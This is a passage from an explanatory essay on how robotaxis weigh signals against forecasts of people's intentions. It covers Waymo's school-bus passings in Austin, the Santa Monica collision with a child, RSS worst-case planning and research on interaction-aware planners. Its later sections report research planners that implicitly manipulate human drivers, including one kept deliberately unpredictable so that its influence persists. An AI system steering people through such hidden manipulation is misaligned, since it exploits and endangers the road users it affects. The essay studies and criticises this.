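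A fixed ranking causes delays when the signal is wrong. If a stop arm jams, a car that always obeys it will sit there until someone intervenes. If one active signal in 1,000 is faulty and holds the car up for ten minutes, the average delay is only 0.6 seconds per active signal. But that average doesn't reflect how bad a rare case can be, such as a stuck car with an ambulance behind it.

The bus driver may also wave the car on. Texas law allows a driver to proceed on that signal, so a car that looked only at the lights and the stop arm would be stricter than the law. A wave is also an explicit signal, so the car can obey it without guessing that the driver would like to leave. But the car has to recognise whom the wave is for. A driver beckoning a child across the road could look much the same on camera, and mistaking that for permission to go would be worse than waiting. It seems reasonable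 for the car to stay put unless the wave is unmistakable, even if that irritates some bus drivers.

Waymo has since had trouble with police hand signals. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they might not stay stopped after an officer signalled them to, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The recall followed a collision involving a car that had been following an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Unlike a stop arm, which stays out for as long as the order lasts, an officer's raised palm may be visible for only a second, and the order still applies if a truck then blocks the view. Software that ranks signals above forecasts therefore needs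 to remember a signal and determine when it has expired.

A robotaxi also has to identify whose signals to follow, because one that obeyed every confident gesture would be easy to misdirect. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer.

Ranking one pair of goals also doesn't change how the car ranks any other pair. In July 2026 Waymo filed another recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. According to the report, the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

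### Austin, 12 January 2026: asking a person

A machine can ask a human when it is unsure, as is often suggested in reply to these difficulties, but the human can be wrong. This happened with a Waymo car in Austin eight weeks after the company had finished installing its fix, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

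Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

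Waymo's November fix probably didn't help here, because the ranking applies only after the software has determined that the signals are on. The car's question suggests that its software had not determined this, and the car then relied on the worker's wrong answer. The NTSB has not explained the worker's mistake. The worker may have had a poor view or too little time, or been misled by the traffic streaming past.

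How much should a car rely on such an answer? Suppose the software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and that remote workers are right 98% of the time. If the signals are active, a worker will say "no" 2% of the time; if they are not, 98% of the time. After a "no", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

So even with a very reliable worker, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that the car is about to pass a bus illegally. Workers would have to be wrong less than about once in 900 answers to bring that chance below 1%. These figures are invented, and Waymo's real ones may be better or worse. A second worker would help less if both were looking at the same unclear video.

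A wrong "yes" would have kept the car waiting a little longer, while a wrong "no" sent it past children boarding a bus. The car was already stopped in a safe place and had no urgent reason to leave, so it could have treated "yes" as final and "no" as one more piece of evidence, and waited until its own cameras showed the arms folded or the bus moving. Asking a person is a good way to make a car more cautious, but if the car uses the answer to be less cautious, the person has to be about as reliable as a forecast would have to be for the car to act on it.

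In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote workers around school buses and the criteria they or the software used to let a car proceed. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January, eight days after the incident on East Oltorf Street.

### The school district's objections and the comparison with human drivers

By late November 2025 the Austin Independent School District had documented 19 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed its school buses. One car did so just after a student had crossed in front of it and was still in the road, according to the district's letter to Waymo, reported by The Robot Report. Five of the 19 incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those five cars may not have had the final fix, which Waymo didn't finish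 installing until 17 November. That delay can't explain later incidents on 1 December, which CBT News reports in *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*, and on 12 January. The district reported another on 14 January, involving a bus on a route for children with special needs.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children usually travel to and from school. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it would comply. Waymo refused, and Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company considered its fixes sufficient. Koopman notes that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from buses, but as far as he knew, it did neither.

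Waymo's best defence is that people drive past school buses too. On 12 January five other vehicles also passed the bus, presumably with human drivers, and four of them did so while the Waymo car was waiting. No Waymo car had hurt a child while passing a bus, and Rivers reports that Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, keeping Waymo's cars off the road for part of the day would put some passengers in more dangerous cars.

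But a crash record does not measure how often cars pass stopped school buses. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass them, but the recall report gives no figures. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate, Koopman puts Waymo's record at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Checking either comparison would require the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars have met, which NHTSA asked for in its December letter. If the cars in Austin had met 2,000 of them, 19 violations would be a rate of about one in 100; with 20,000, it would be about one in 1,000.

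A comparison of averages also leaves out what happens after a driver is caught. Koopman says only 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras reoffend. That may be partly because most people rarely meet a school bus, but a fine probably does make a driver more careful. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so a citation to one car doesn't change how any of them drive until the company updates them. A pause during school travel times would have kept the cars away from school buses in the meantime. The district's request for a pause looks reasonable, since Waymo had already told it once that the problem was fixed. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service on school days in one city, until it had evidence that the fix worked.

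### The investigations since then

NHTSA closed its original investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, which examines whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same article says NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents from its public filing.

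Most of the incidents came after the fix, so Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, but the fix may still have made incidents less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the following year contained roughly four times as many school weeks. If the weekly number of incidents had halved, two-thirds of the total would still have come after the fix.

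The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and has not yet determined their probable cause. It can recommend changes but cannot order them. NHTSA can press for a new or wider recall, but it first has to sort the later incidents by cause. If a car detected the signals and moved anyway, that would suggest that the ranking failed. If the car never detected them, or a remote worker told it to proceed, it would need a different repair. In its December letter, the agency asked Waymo for video of each incident, along with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, which should help distinguish these cases.

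## The Waymo collision with a child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl crossing the street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Her injuries were minor. In Austin, flashing lights and stop arms had signalled Waymo's cars to wait. The car in Santa Monica had no such signal, and it could not forecast what the girl intended because an SUV hid her until just before the crash. It could still have driven more slowly because it was near a school at drop-off time.

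### The crash and the investigations

The fullest account so far is the preliminary one in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The robotaxi had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street, and was driving north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, on the side away from the robotaxi, and hurried across the road between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The robotaxi, which was doing 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

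The speed limit at that point was 25 mph. The street was still in a school zone, but a stricter 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The NTSB has not said how fast the car was going when it left the stricter zone. Police said the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from a crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

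Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It added that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared her a worse injury.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution before the child appeared, given that it was so close to a school during drop-off. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the investigation, mentions double-parked vehicles, a crossing guard and other children nearby. The agency's questions to Waymo, reproduced in the company's reply, include how its cars detect children and how often each car has driven through a school zone. By September 2026 the NTSB had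 published only its preliminary findings, without a probable cause.

### What a lower speed would have changed

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before it starts to brake plus the distance it covers while braking. A car that brakes after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slows at 7 metres per second squared needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph, but 3.7 metres from 10 mph.

Under the same assumptions, the girl would have been roughly 7.4 metres away when she came into view. The robotaxi would have covered about half of that distance before it began to brake, and the rest while slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph. A human driver who braked equally hard but hit her at 14 mph would have started braking only 0.3 seconds later than the robotaxi, or 0.8 seconds after she appeared. The table shows what would have happened at other speeds if she had appeared at the same distance.

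| Approach speed | Robotaxi (brakes after 0.5 s) | Attentive driver (brakes after 0.8 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 22 mph | Hits her at 25 mph |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in 6.6 m | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in 5.3 m | Stops in 7.1 m |
| 10 mph | Stops in 3.7 m | Stops in 5.0 m |

At 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 metres earlier, the robotaxi would have stopped before reaching the girl, whatever its delay and steady braking rate, provided both were the same as at 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes more room (17² − 6² = 253) than stopping from 15 mph (15² = 225). The girl came from the car's left and it hit her with its right front corner, so she had nearly got past it. A slower car might have reached her path only after she had left it.

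All this is hindsight. Whether the car should have been going more slowly depends on what it could have known before she appeared.

### Caution based on place and time

When a car cannot see a person, it has no movements to observe, so it can infer the person's goal only from the prior. That prior is still a forecast, but it is about the street, specifically how often someone runs out from a queue of cars there at that time of day. The robotaxi had plenty of evidence about this, since it had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was passing a queue of cars at the hour when parents drop off their children.

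Slowing from 17 mph to 10 mph for 30 metres adds about three seconds to a trip. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car once in every 2,000 passes outside a school at drop-off time, but once in a million on an ordinary street. If slowing down prevented all of these collisions, the total delay for each one avoided would be 100 minutes outside the school and about 35 days on the ordinary street. The rates are invented, but even if the true rate outside the school were a tenth of that, avoiding one collision with a child would add less than 17 hours of delay, spread over 20,000 trips, which seems well worth it.

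Speed limits near schools rest on the same reasoning, but they are crude. By the estimate above, the robotaxi was only about 5 metres past the end of the 15-mph zone when the girl came into view, and the danger from the queue had hardly changed. A car that can recognise a school queue should slow down for the queue as well as for the sign. Some robotaxis may not even obey the sign. In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones, as described in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on Tesla.

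### The case for planning for the worst

Worst-case planning works without even the prior, because it needs only limits on what other people might do, such as how fast a child can run.

This has advantages over relying on forecasts. An overconfident predictor, like the one Zoox blamed for its Las Vegas crash, can't make the car less cautious. In Tempe, a planner that allowed for every path a person could walk would have had to allow for the woman continuing into the car's lane. The limits are also numbers that a regulator or a court can read and dispute before anyone gets hurt, which is hard to do with the contents of a large neural network.

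Worst-case planning also reduces the need to prove safety by driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving, and suggest that society would want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. Confirming that from crash statistics would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving. In principle, the developer would have to repeat the driving after every change to the planning software. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update of this kind.

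The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules. The simplest rule is for following another car. The car behind must keep a gap of at least

v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, and t is the response time of the car behind. The first two terms give the distance that the car behind covers during its response time, on the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating at a. The third is the distance it then needs to stop if it brakes at b. The last is the distance in which the car in front would stop if it braked at B, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

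If two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap has to be 10 + 0.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres. The cars cover that distance in a little over one second.

Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the car behind must start braking at b or harder within its response time. The formula makes the minimum gap just large enough for the car to either get back to a safe gap or stop without a collision. Repeating the argument for each such episode proves that the car behind never hits the car in front, provided that the car in front never brakes harder than B and never reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover to prove a version of this result, that cars obeying the RSS rules for following do not collide, and carries the proof over to working code.

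### Would it stop traffic?

However, a car that assumed the worst everywhere would hardly move. If B has no upper limit, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as though it could stop dead, and the gap in the example grows from 22 metres to 47. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to drop back each time. At a junction beside a tall building, a hidden car could always be approaching fast enough to cause a crash, so the robotaxi would never pull out. Robots that plan this way can also freeze in a crowd.

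Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree, so RSS covers only "reasonable" worst cases. Its limits can vary, for example between dry roads and ice, and regulators could set them. By January 2022, Germany's rules already let a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 metres per second squared. With B at 10, the gap in the example is 27 metres, which is quite practical. Safety rules for factory robots also use set separation distances.

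This is a good answer to the objection about traffic, but the proof then covers only behaviour within the chosen limits. If B is 8 and the driver ahead brakes at 9, the car behind may hit them even though it obeyed every rule. A developer that picks its own limits also has a commercial reason to pick ones that keep its cars moving.

### Hidden people under the RSS rules

RSS requires the car to assume that any spot it cannot see might contain a road user moving at any speed, except where the rules class that as unreasonable. At the junction beside the building, for instance, the rules set a maximum speed for hidden traffic, so the car can edge out slowly enough to be safe from anyone driving below that speed.

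One of the RSS paper's examples is a child behind a parked car. The rule for this case is surprisingly lenient, because it lets the car assume that the hidden pedestrian will not cut in front of it. Applied as written, it would apparently have let the robotaxi pass the queue at 17 mph. RSS is designed so that the car never causes a crash, but a pedestrian who steps out too late for the car to stop can be held responsible under the model, so a car can comply with RSS and still hit a child. That may be a workable way to divide blame between two drivers, but it is a poor way to decide how fast to drive past a school, because nine-year-olds cannot be relied on to look before they step out.

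The paper lets the limits vary with location, so a regulator could require cars near a school at drop-off time to allow for a child running out. Even then, the rule could not require complete safety, because any moving car could hit a child who ran out right in front of it. If the queue is one metre from the car's path, a child running at 4 metres per second covers that distance in a quarter of a second, before a car with a half-second delay begins to brake.

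A workable rule would have to say which collisions the car must be able to avoid. It might require the car to stop for any child who appears at least 4 metres ahead, which would limit it to just over 10 mph. The car could still hit a child who appeared closer, but at no more than that speed. A rule like this combines the two approaches. The place and time determine when it applies, and while it applies the car plans for the worst case without predicting whether a particular child will run out.

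### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

In April 2022, the standards body IEEE published standard 2846, which covers a set of common driving situations. For each one, it lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when they build a safety model such as RSS. In slides on the final draft, IEEE (2022) defined reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A child running out from a school queue surely meets that definition.

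But the situations listed in the IEEE draft did not fit the Santa Monica crash well. The draft covered hidden road users only at intersections, and people crossing the road only in or near a crosswalk. The girl crossed in the middle of a block. IEEE did not intend the list to be complete, so a developer could add her case, but could also follow the list and leave it out.

The draft also gave the limits as symbols, without numbers. For example, it required a maximum speed for pedestrians but did not say what that speed should be. A research review that IEEE prepared alongside the standard listed top speeds that included 1.8 metres per second for walking, 4.0 for jogging and 12.4 for a running jaywalker, which is about as fast as Usain Bolt at his peak. If the maximum were set at walking speed, cars would not allow for a running child, but if it were set at 12.4 metres per second, they would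 have to crawl past every pavement.

In 2024, IEEE published standard 3321, a guide to choosing and checking the values. According to the IEEE working group's web page, neither document guarantees that a car is safe overall, and standard 2846 does not cover errors in what a car perceives or predicts. It seems best for regulators to set these values for places like school streets, as Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proposed for RSS. Otherwise two companies could both follow the standard and drive past the same queue at very different speeds.

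### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's figure of 14 mph for a human driver came from what it called a peer-reviewed model, probably NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). In undated slides, Trent Victor of Waymo describes NIEON as a model of a driver who is always watching the developing conflict. Researchers fitted its response times to those of real drivers who were unimpaired and had their eyes on the road. The slides cite a "surprise-based" method, which roughly means measuring response time from when another road user does something the driver did not expect. In Santa Monica, that would be about when the girl came out from behind the Suburban.

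This comparison is demanding in one way, because it uses a driver who never looks away, while real drivers look at their phones, talk to passengers and get tired. A robotaxi that beats such a driver has reacted very well, and Waymo's figures support that conclusion for the last second or so before the crash.

A comparison that begins when the girl appears gives the model driver the robotaxi's speed of 17 mph and its position on the road, so it does not show that the car approached the queue at a sensible speed. The main thing a careful driver does near a school is slow down before anything has happened. By the estimates in the table, an attentive driver who had slowed to 13 mph would have stopped in time, despite reacting later than the robotaxi did.

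Including the choice of speed could also make Waymo look better. At 25 mph, the legal limit, the same attentive driver would have hit the girl before starting to brake. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies self-driving cars, pointed out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit while many people in school zones do not. The robotaxi was more careful than most drivers if they pass that queue at 25 mph, but less careful than it should have been if careful drivers pass it at 10 mph.

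Measuring how fast people drive along 24th Street at 8:30 on school mornings would help to settle this. Waymo could then start its comparison when the car turned onto the street, and give the model driver a speed that careful drivers choose there.

Crash rates also reflect approach speed, since cars that go too fast near schools should hit more people there. Waymo publishes how its driverless cars' crash rates compare with those of human drivers on surface streets, but a good average over all those streets could hide a poor record outside schools. The count of school-zone trips that NHTSA requested would allow a separate rate for school zones. That rate would be very rough, because federal records showed only one earlier case of a Waymo car making contact with a child, according to KQED.

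## How pedestrians and drivers respond to a car that forecasts them

People who see a self-driving car coming usually adjust to it, though the girl in Santa Monica probably had no time to react to the robotaxi. A pedestrian waits to see if the car slows, and a driver opens a gap for it or closes one. Their next move depends partly on what the car does, so a planner that ignores their reactions will often mispredict them. A planner that includes those reactions can drive more smoothly, but it can also use them to make people yield. People also learn what makes a car stop, and can then make it stop on purpose.

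### The freezing robot problem

A robot that predicts people's movements as if they would not react to it can stop in a crowd. Once the crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner rates every path forward as unsafe. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

Suppose people stand at random in a room, one per square metre on average, and a robot forecasts only that each will stay within a metre of their current position for the next second. Circles of that radius around each person cover about 96% of the floor, so the robot has almost nowhere to go. Better forecasts would shrink the circles. But people get through tight crowds because others make room for them, so even perfect forecasts of where everyone would walk if the robot weren't there may leave no gap wide enough for it.

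The remedy is to forecast the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, treat the robot as one more walker and give each combination of paths a joint probability:

P(all paths) is proportional to P(robot's path) × P(person 1's path) × … × P(person n's path) × C.

C is a factor that shrinks when any two walkers come too close at the same moment. Without it, the forecasts would be independent of each other, as they were for the robot that froze. Because of C, the most probable combination of paths can be one in which the robot moves ahead and someone shifts half a step aside. The program looks for the most probable combination, the robot takes its next step in it, and the program repeats the calculation with new observations.

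The researchers tested this over about three months, in 488 runs where a robot had to cross six metres of a university cafeteria among diners at lunchtime. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best version. At crowd densities near one person per square metre, that version did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

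An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which probably affected how people moved. People also had to notice the robot before they would make room for it. Diners barely saw the first, slimmer version, so the researchers enlarged it to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat.

A robot is less cautious when its plan relies on people making room. If someone looking at a phone doesn't step aside, the robot is heading for a place that is still occupied. A slow robot can stop in time, but a car relying on the same assumption at 40 mph may not.

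### Planning around a driver's reaction

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied a similar idea to driving. Cars that predict other drivers' paths and then stay out of the way tend to be defensive and hard to read, they argued. Their car instead considers how a driver would respond to each thing it might do. It solves one optimisation inside another:

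- car's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H\*(u_R))
- driver's response u_H\*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

Here u_R is a series of steering and acceleration commands for the car, and u_H is the driver's series. R_R and R_H are their rewards, which depend on things like speed and distance from other cars. For each candidate plan for the car, the inner step computes the driver's best response, and the outer step scores the plan assuming she responds that way.

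Suppose the car is about to change lanes and can merge ahead of a driver or behind her. For the car, merging ahead scores 5 if she brakes and −100 if she doesn't, and merging behind scores 0. For the driver, braking scores −2 and a crash scores −100, so the inner step predicts that she will brake, and merging ahead scores highest in the outer step. The calculation leaves out the chance that she hasn't seen the car. If that chance is above about 5%, merging ahead is the worse choice. If a crash scores −5,000 for the car instead of −100, the limit drops to 0.1%.

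A real car has far too many possible plans to list, so the program starts with one and improves it in small steps. At each step it needs to know how a small change to the plan would affect the car's reward:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H) × (du_H\*/du_R).

The first term is the direct effect. The second is the effect through the driver, and its last factor measures how much her best response changes when the car's plan changes. A planner that treats her as a moving obstacle sets that factor to zero. Including the factor lets the car find manoeuvres that work only because she reacts.

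The method greatly simplifies human drivers. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains that solving the encounter as a full game, in which the car and the driver reason about each other, would take too much computing and would describe people badly, since they don't solve games in everyday traffic. The method therefore assumes that the driver can tell what the car will do over the next few moments and responds to that plan without trying to influence it. The researchers learned the driver's reward function from people driving in a simulator and used the same function for everyone.

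Ten licensed drivers then used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a simple simulator. In the comparison runs, the researchers rewarded the self-driving car only for driving safely and quickly. In each of the others, they added a reward for a particular effect on the human driver. The car merged in front of her to slow her down, straddled two lanes to make her move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get her to go first.

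All three attempts to influence drivers worked. Drivers went significantly slower, moved to the side the car was aiming for, and went first at the junction significantly more often. As one would expect, they did not match the model driver exactly. Testing ten people in a simulator is enough to show that a car can influence how drivers behave, but not how they would react when a crash could hurt them. Sadigh also considers it a serious limitation that the method handled only one human driver at a time.

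### When influence becomes manipulation

In the experiment, the researchers programmed the car to affect the driver. But Sadigh and colleagues also found that a car would merge in front of someone just to reach its own goal faster. If a car's planner predicts people's reactions and rewards progress, it will find ways to cause the reactions that help it, even if nobody programs it to influence people. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that optimising the car's reward in this way can "implicitly manipulate" the human driver.

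People influence each other on the road all the time. A driver who needs to change lanes indicates, edges over and waits for someone to ease off. Sadigh's later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting behaviour as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. A car that never edged over might wait a long time at the end of a slip road, with traffic coming up behind it.

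One reasonable test is whether a manoeuvre would still work if the other driver knew exactly what the car was doing and why. A car that edges over with its indicator on passes this test, because the driver can see that it is trying to enter the gap and can refuse to yield. The test isn't enough by itself, because a car that straddles two lanes leaves her little choice however well she understands it. She also needs an acceptable way to refuse, so the car should move slowly enough to pull back if she doesn't yield, as a contingency planner would require.

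A car can use some manoeuvres to find out what another driver is like. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had their car inch forward at a junction to see whether the other driver would let it through. It learned about drivers' style and attention much better this way than by watching passively. Human drivers do this too, and moving a few centimetres at walking pace seems harmless. Moving towards someone at speed to check whether she is paying attention would be reckless, because she may not notice the car.

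*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that cars planned this way are becoming more aggressive, and proposes that they also count the inconvenience they cause to others. In the merging example, a car that weighed the driver's loss of 2 units equally with its own gain of 5 would still merge ahead, but it would wait if it gained only 1. This is a sensible addition, and the paper finds that courtesy also helps explain how people drive. But somebody has to choose the weight, and a company whose customers want to arrive sooner has a reason to set it low.

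### Drivers learn to stop yielding

A car's influence may not last. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), people met a simulated self-driving car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car used the same kind of nested planning and was rewarded for slowing the human driver down. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a wheel and pedals.

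At first people tended to yield. By the end, the online participants passed the car significantly more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded even at first. The ten drivers also got significantly farther along the road in their last encounters than in their first. Before meeting the car, they had practised until they scored like experts, so better handling alone probably doesn't explain the change.

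The researchers blame the planner's fixed model of people, which predicts that a driver will brake when the car cuts in, no matter how many times the car has already done it. In the merging example, a driver who is tired of being cut off may speed up instead. Once she does so more than about 5% of the time, merging ahead becomes a mistake, but a planner with the fixed model will keep doing it. The car's reliance on a forecast can therefore make the forecast wrong.

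Sagheb and colleagues' solution is a planner that also predicts how people will adapt. They tested a simplified version on a drone that crossed paths with 11 people in a room, 25 times with this planner and 25 times with a standard one. The new planner was designed to keep people unsure of the drone's goal, so the drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when someone was very close. It spent significantly less time backing away from people than it did with the standard planner.

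They then tested the full version in the driving simulator with 20 people, who met the car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection with each planner. The new planner kept its influence, while the standard one and a copy with random noise added to its driving lost theirs. Drivers found the new car harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. It had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy one on the highway.

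That result is technically impressive, but driving this way is a poor choice. The influence lasted because people couldn't work out what the car would do, so the method fails the test of openness. Other road users depend on being able to predict a car, so it seems better to build a predictable one and accept that it will sometimes have to wait.

Real drivers may adapt more slowly than these participants, who met the same car dozens of times in one sitting and earned points for getting ahead. But a company's robotaxis all run much the same software, so a driver who learns how to get ahead of one can use the same tactic on the rest of the fleet.

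### The crosswalk game

Pedestrians can also adapt. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the economist Adam Millard-Ball treats a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. The following payoffs are invented for illustration. Either side loses 1 unit from a short delay, and in a collision the pedestrian loses 1,000 units and the car loses 500.

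| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian 0, car −1 | Pedestrian −1,000, car −500 |
| Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian −1, car −1 | Pedestrian −1, car 0 |

A pedestrian who waits always loses 1 unit, while one who crosses loses nothing if the car yields and 1,000 units if it doesn't. Crossing is therefore better only if the chance of the car driving on is below 0.1%. Human drivers may be distracted, drunk or in a hurry, so it often makes sense to wait for them. If a self-driving car is certain to yield, the pedestrian does better by crossing every time.

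Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity around cautious self-driving cars. He thought this could help make cities better places to walk, but might also put people off using the cars, because they would be slow in busy streets. So it isn't obvious that anyone should try to stop pedestrians from taking advantage of the cars' caution. At a marked crosswalk, a pedestrian often has the right of way, and a car that always stops there is only obeying the law.

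Intention forecasts make it even easier to stop a car. Someone who wants to stop a car that brakes only for people already in the road has to step into traffic, but a step towards the kerb is enough if the car brakes for anyone it expects to cross. With the payoffs in the table, the car should yield whenever the probability of crossing is above 1/500, or 0.2%.

Even with a well-calibrated predictor, the car would have to stop for pedestrians who only pretend they are about to cross. In the earlier bus-stop example, 80% of people who meant to cross stepped towards the road, and so did 20% of those who didn't. Suppose bluffing becomes so common that the second figure rises to 60%. A step towards the road would then raise a 10% prior to only 13%, compared with 31% before. A well-calibrated predictor would reflect that drop, but 13% is still far above the 0.2% threshold for stopping.

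People sometimes take advantage of cars that won't hit them. In September 2024, a passenger in San Francisco filmed men standing in front of her Waymo car and asking for her phone number while the car waited. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, warn that very cautious cars may invite minor bullying by pedestrians. Neither the video nor the warning shows how common this is.

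The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive, which the company considered necessary for operating in a city as busy as San Francisco. More assertive driving can reduce needless delays, such as when a car waits for someone who is plainly chatting on the pavement, but it can't do much about people who are willing to step out. In the game, a pedestrian who cares only about saving time waits only if the risk of being hit is above 0.1%, and no company should aim for a risk that high. A fine for deliberately blocking a car would be a much better deterrent. A fine of 100 units would outweigh the time saved if more than 1% of offenders had to pay it. Robotaxis have cameras that could help identify offenders, although the footage would also show many people who had done nothing wrong.

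### A simulator study with 25 pedestrians

A car can also use an intention forecast to avoid waiting for people who don't mean to cross. *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making* (Varga, Brand and colleagues, 2025) tested how much time this saves. Twenty-five people walked up to a street projected on a wall while a simulated self-driving car approached. They used a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross.

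The researchers compared three ways of controlling the car. The cautious one ignored the joystick and stopped for anyone near or on the crossing when a collision was close enough. The rule-based one used simple thresholds, such as yielding if the stated intention was above 0.5. The predictive one used a model of how pedestrians respond to an approaching car and repeatedly planned the car's speed to balance comfort, progress and safety.

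The main measurements came from two situations in which people hesitated at the roadside. In one they then crossed ahead of the car, and in the other they let it go first.

| Controller | Average time when the pedestrian went first | Average time when the car went first | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 28.5 s | 29.7 s | 5 |
| Rule-based | 18.9 s | 16.1 s | 14 |
| Predictive | 27.5 s | 17.2 s | 5 |

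Encounters usually ended sooner when the car used the stated intention. The predictive controller's average of 27.5 seconds includes a few very long encounters, in which people hesitated halfway across and the car kept changing speed. In the other encounters, it did about as well as the simple rules, and many participants couldn't tell the two apart. The researchers suggest that prediction may be more useful in complicated scenes with several people, but they did not test that.

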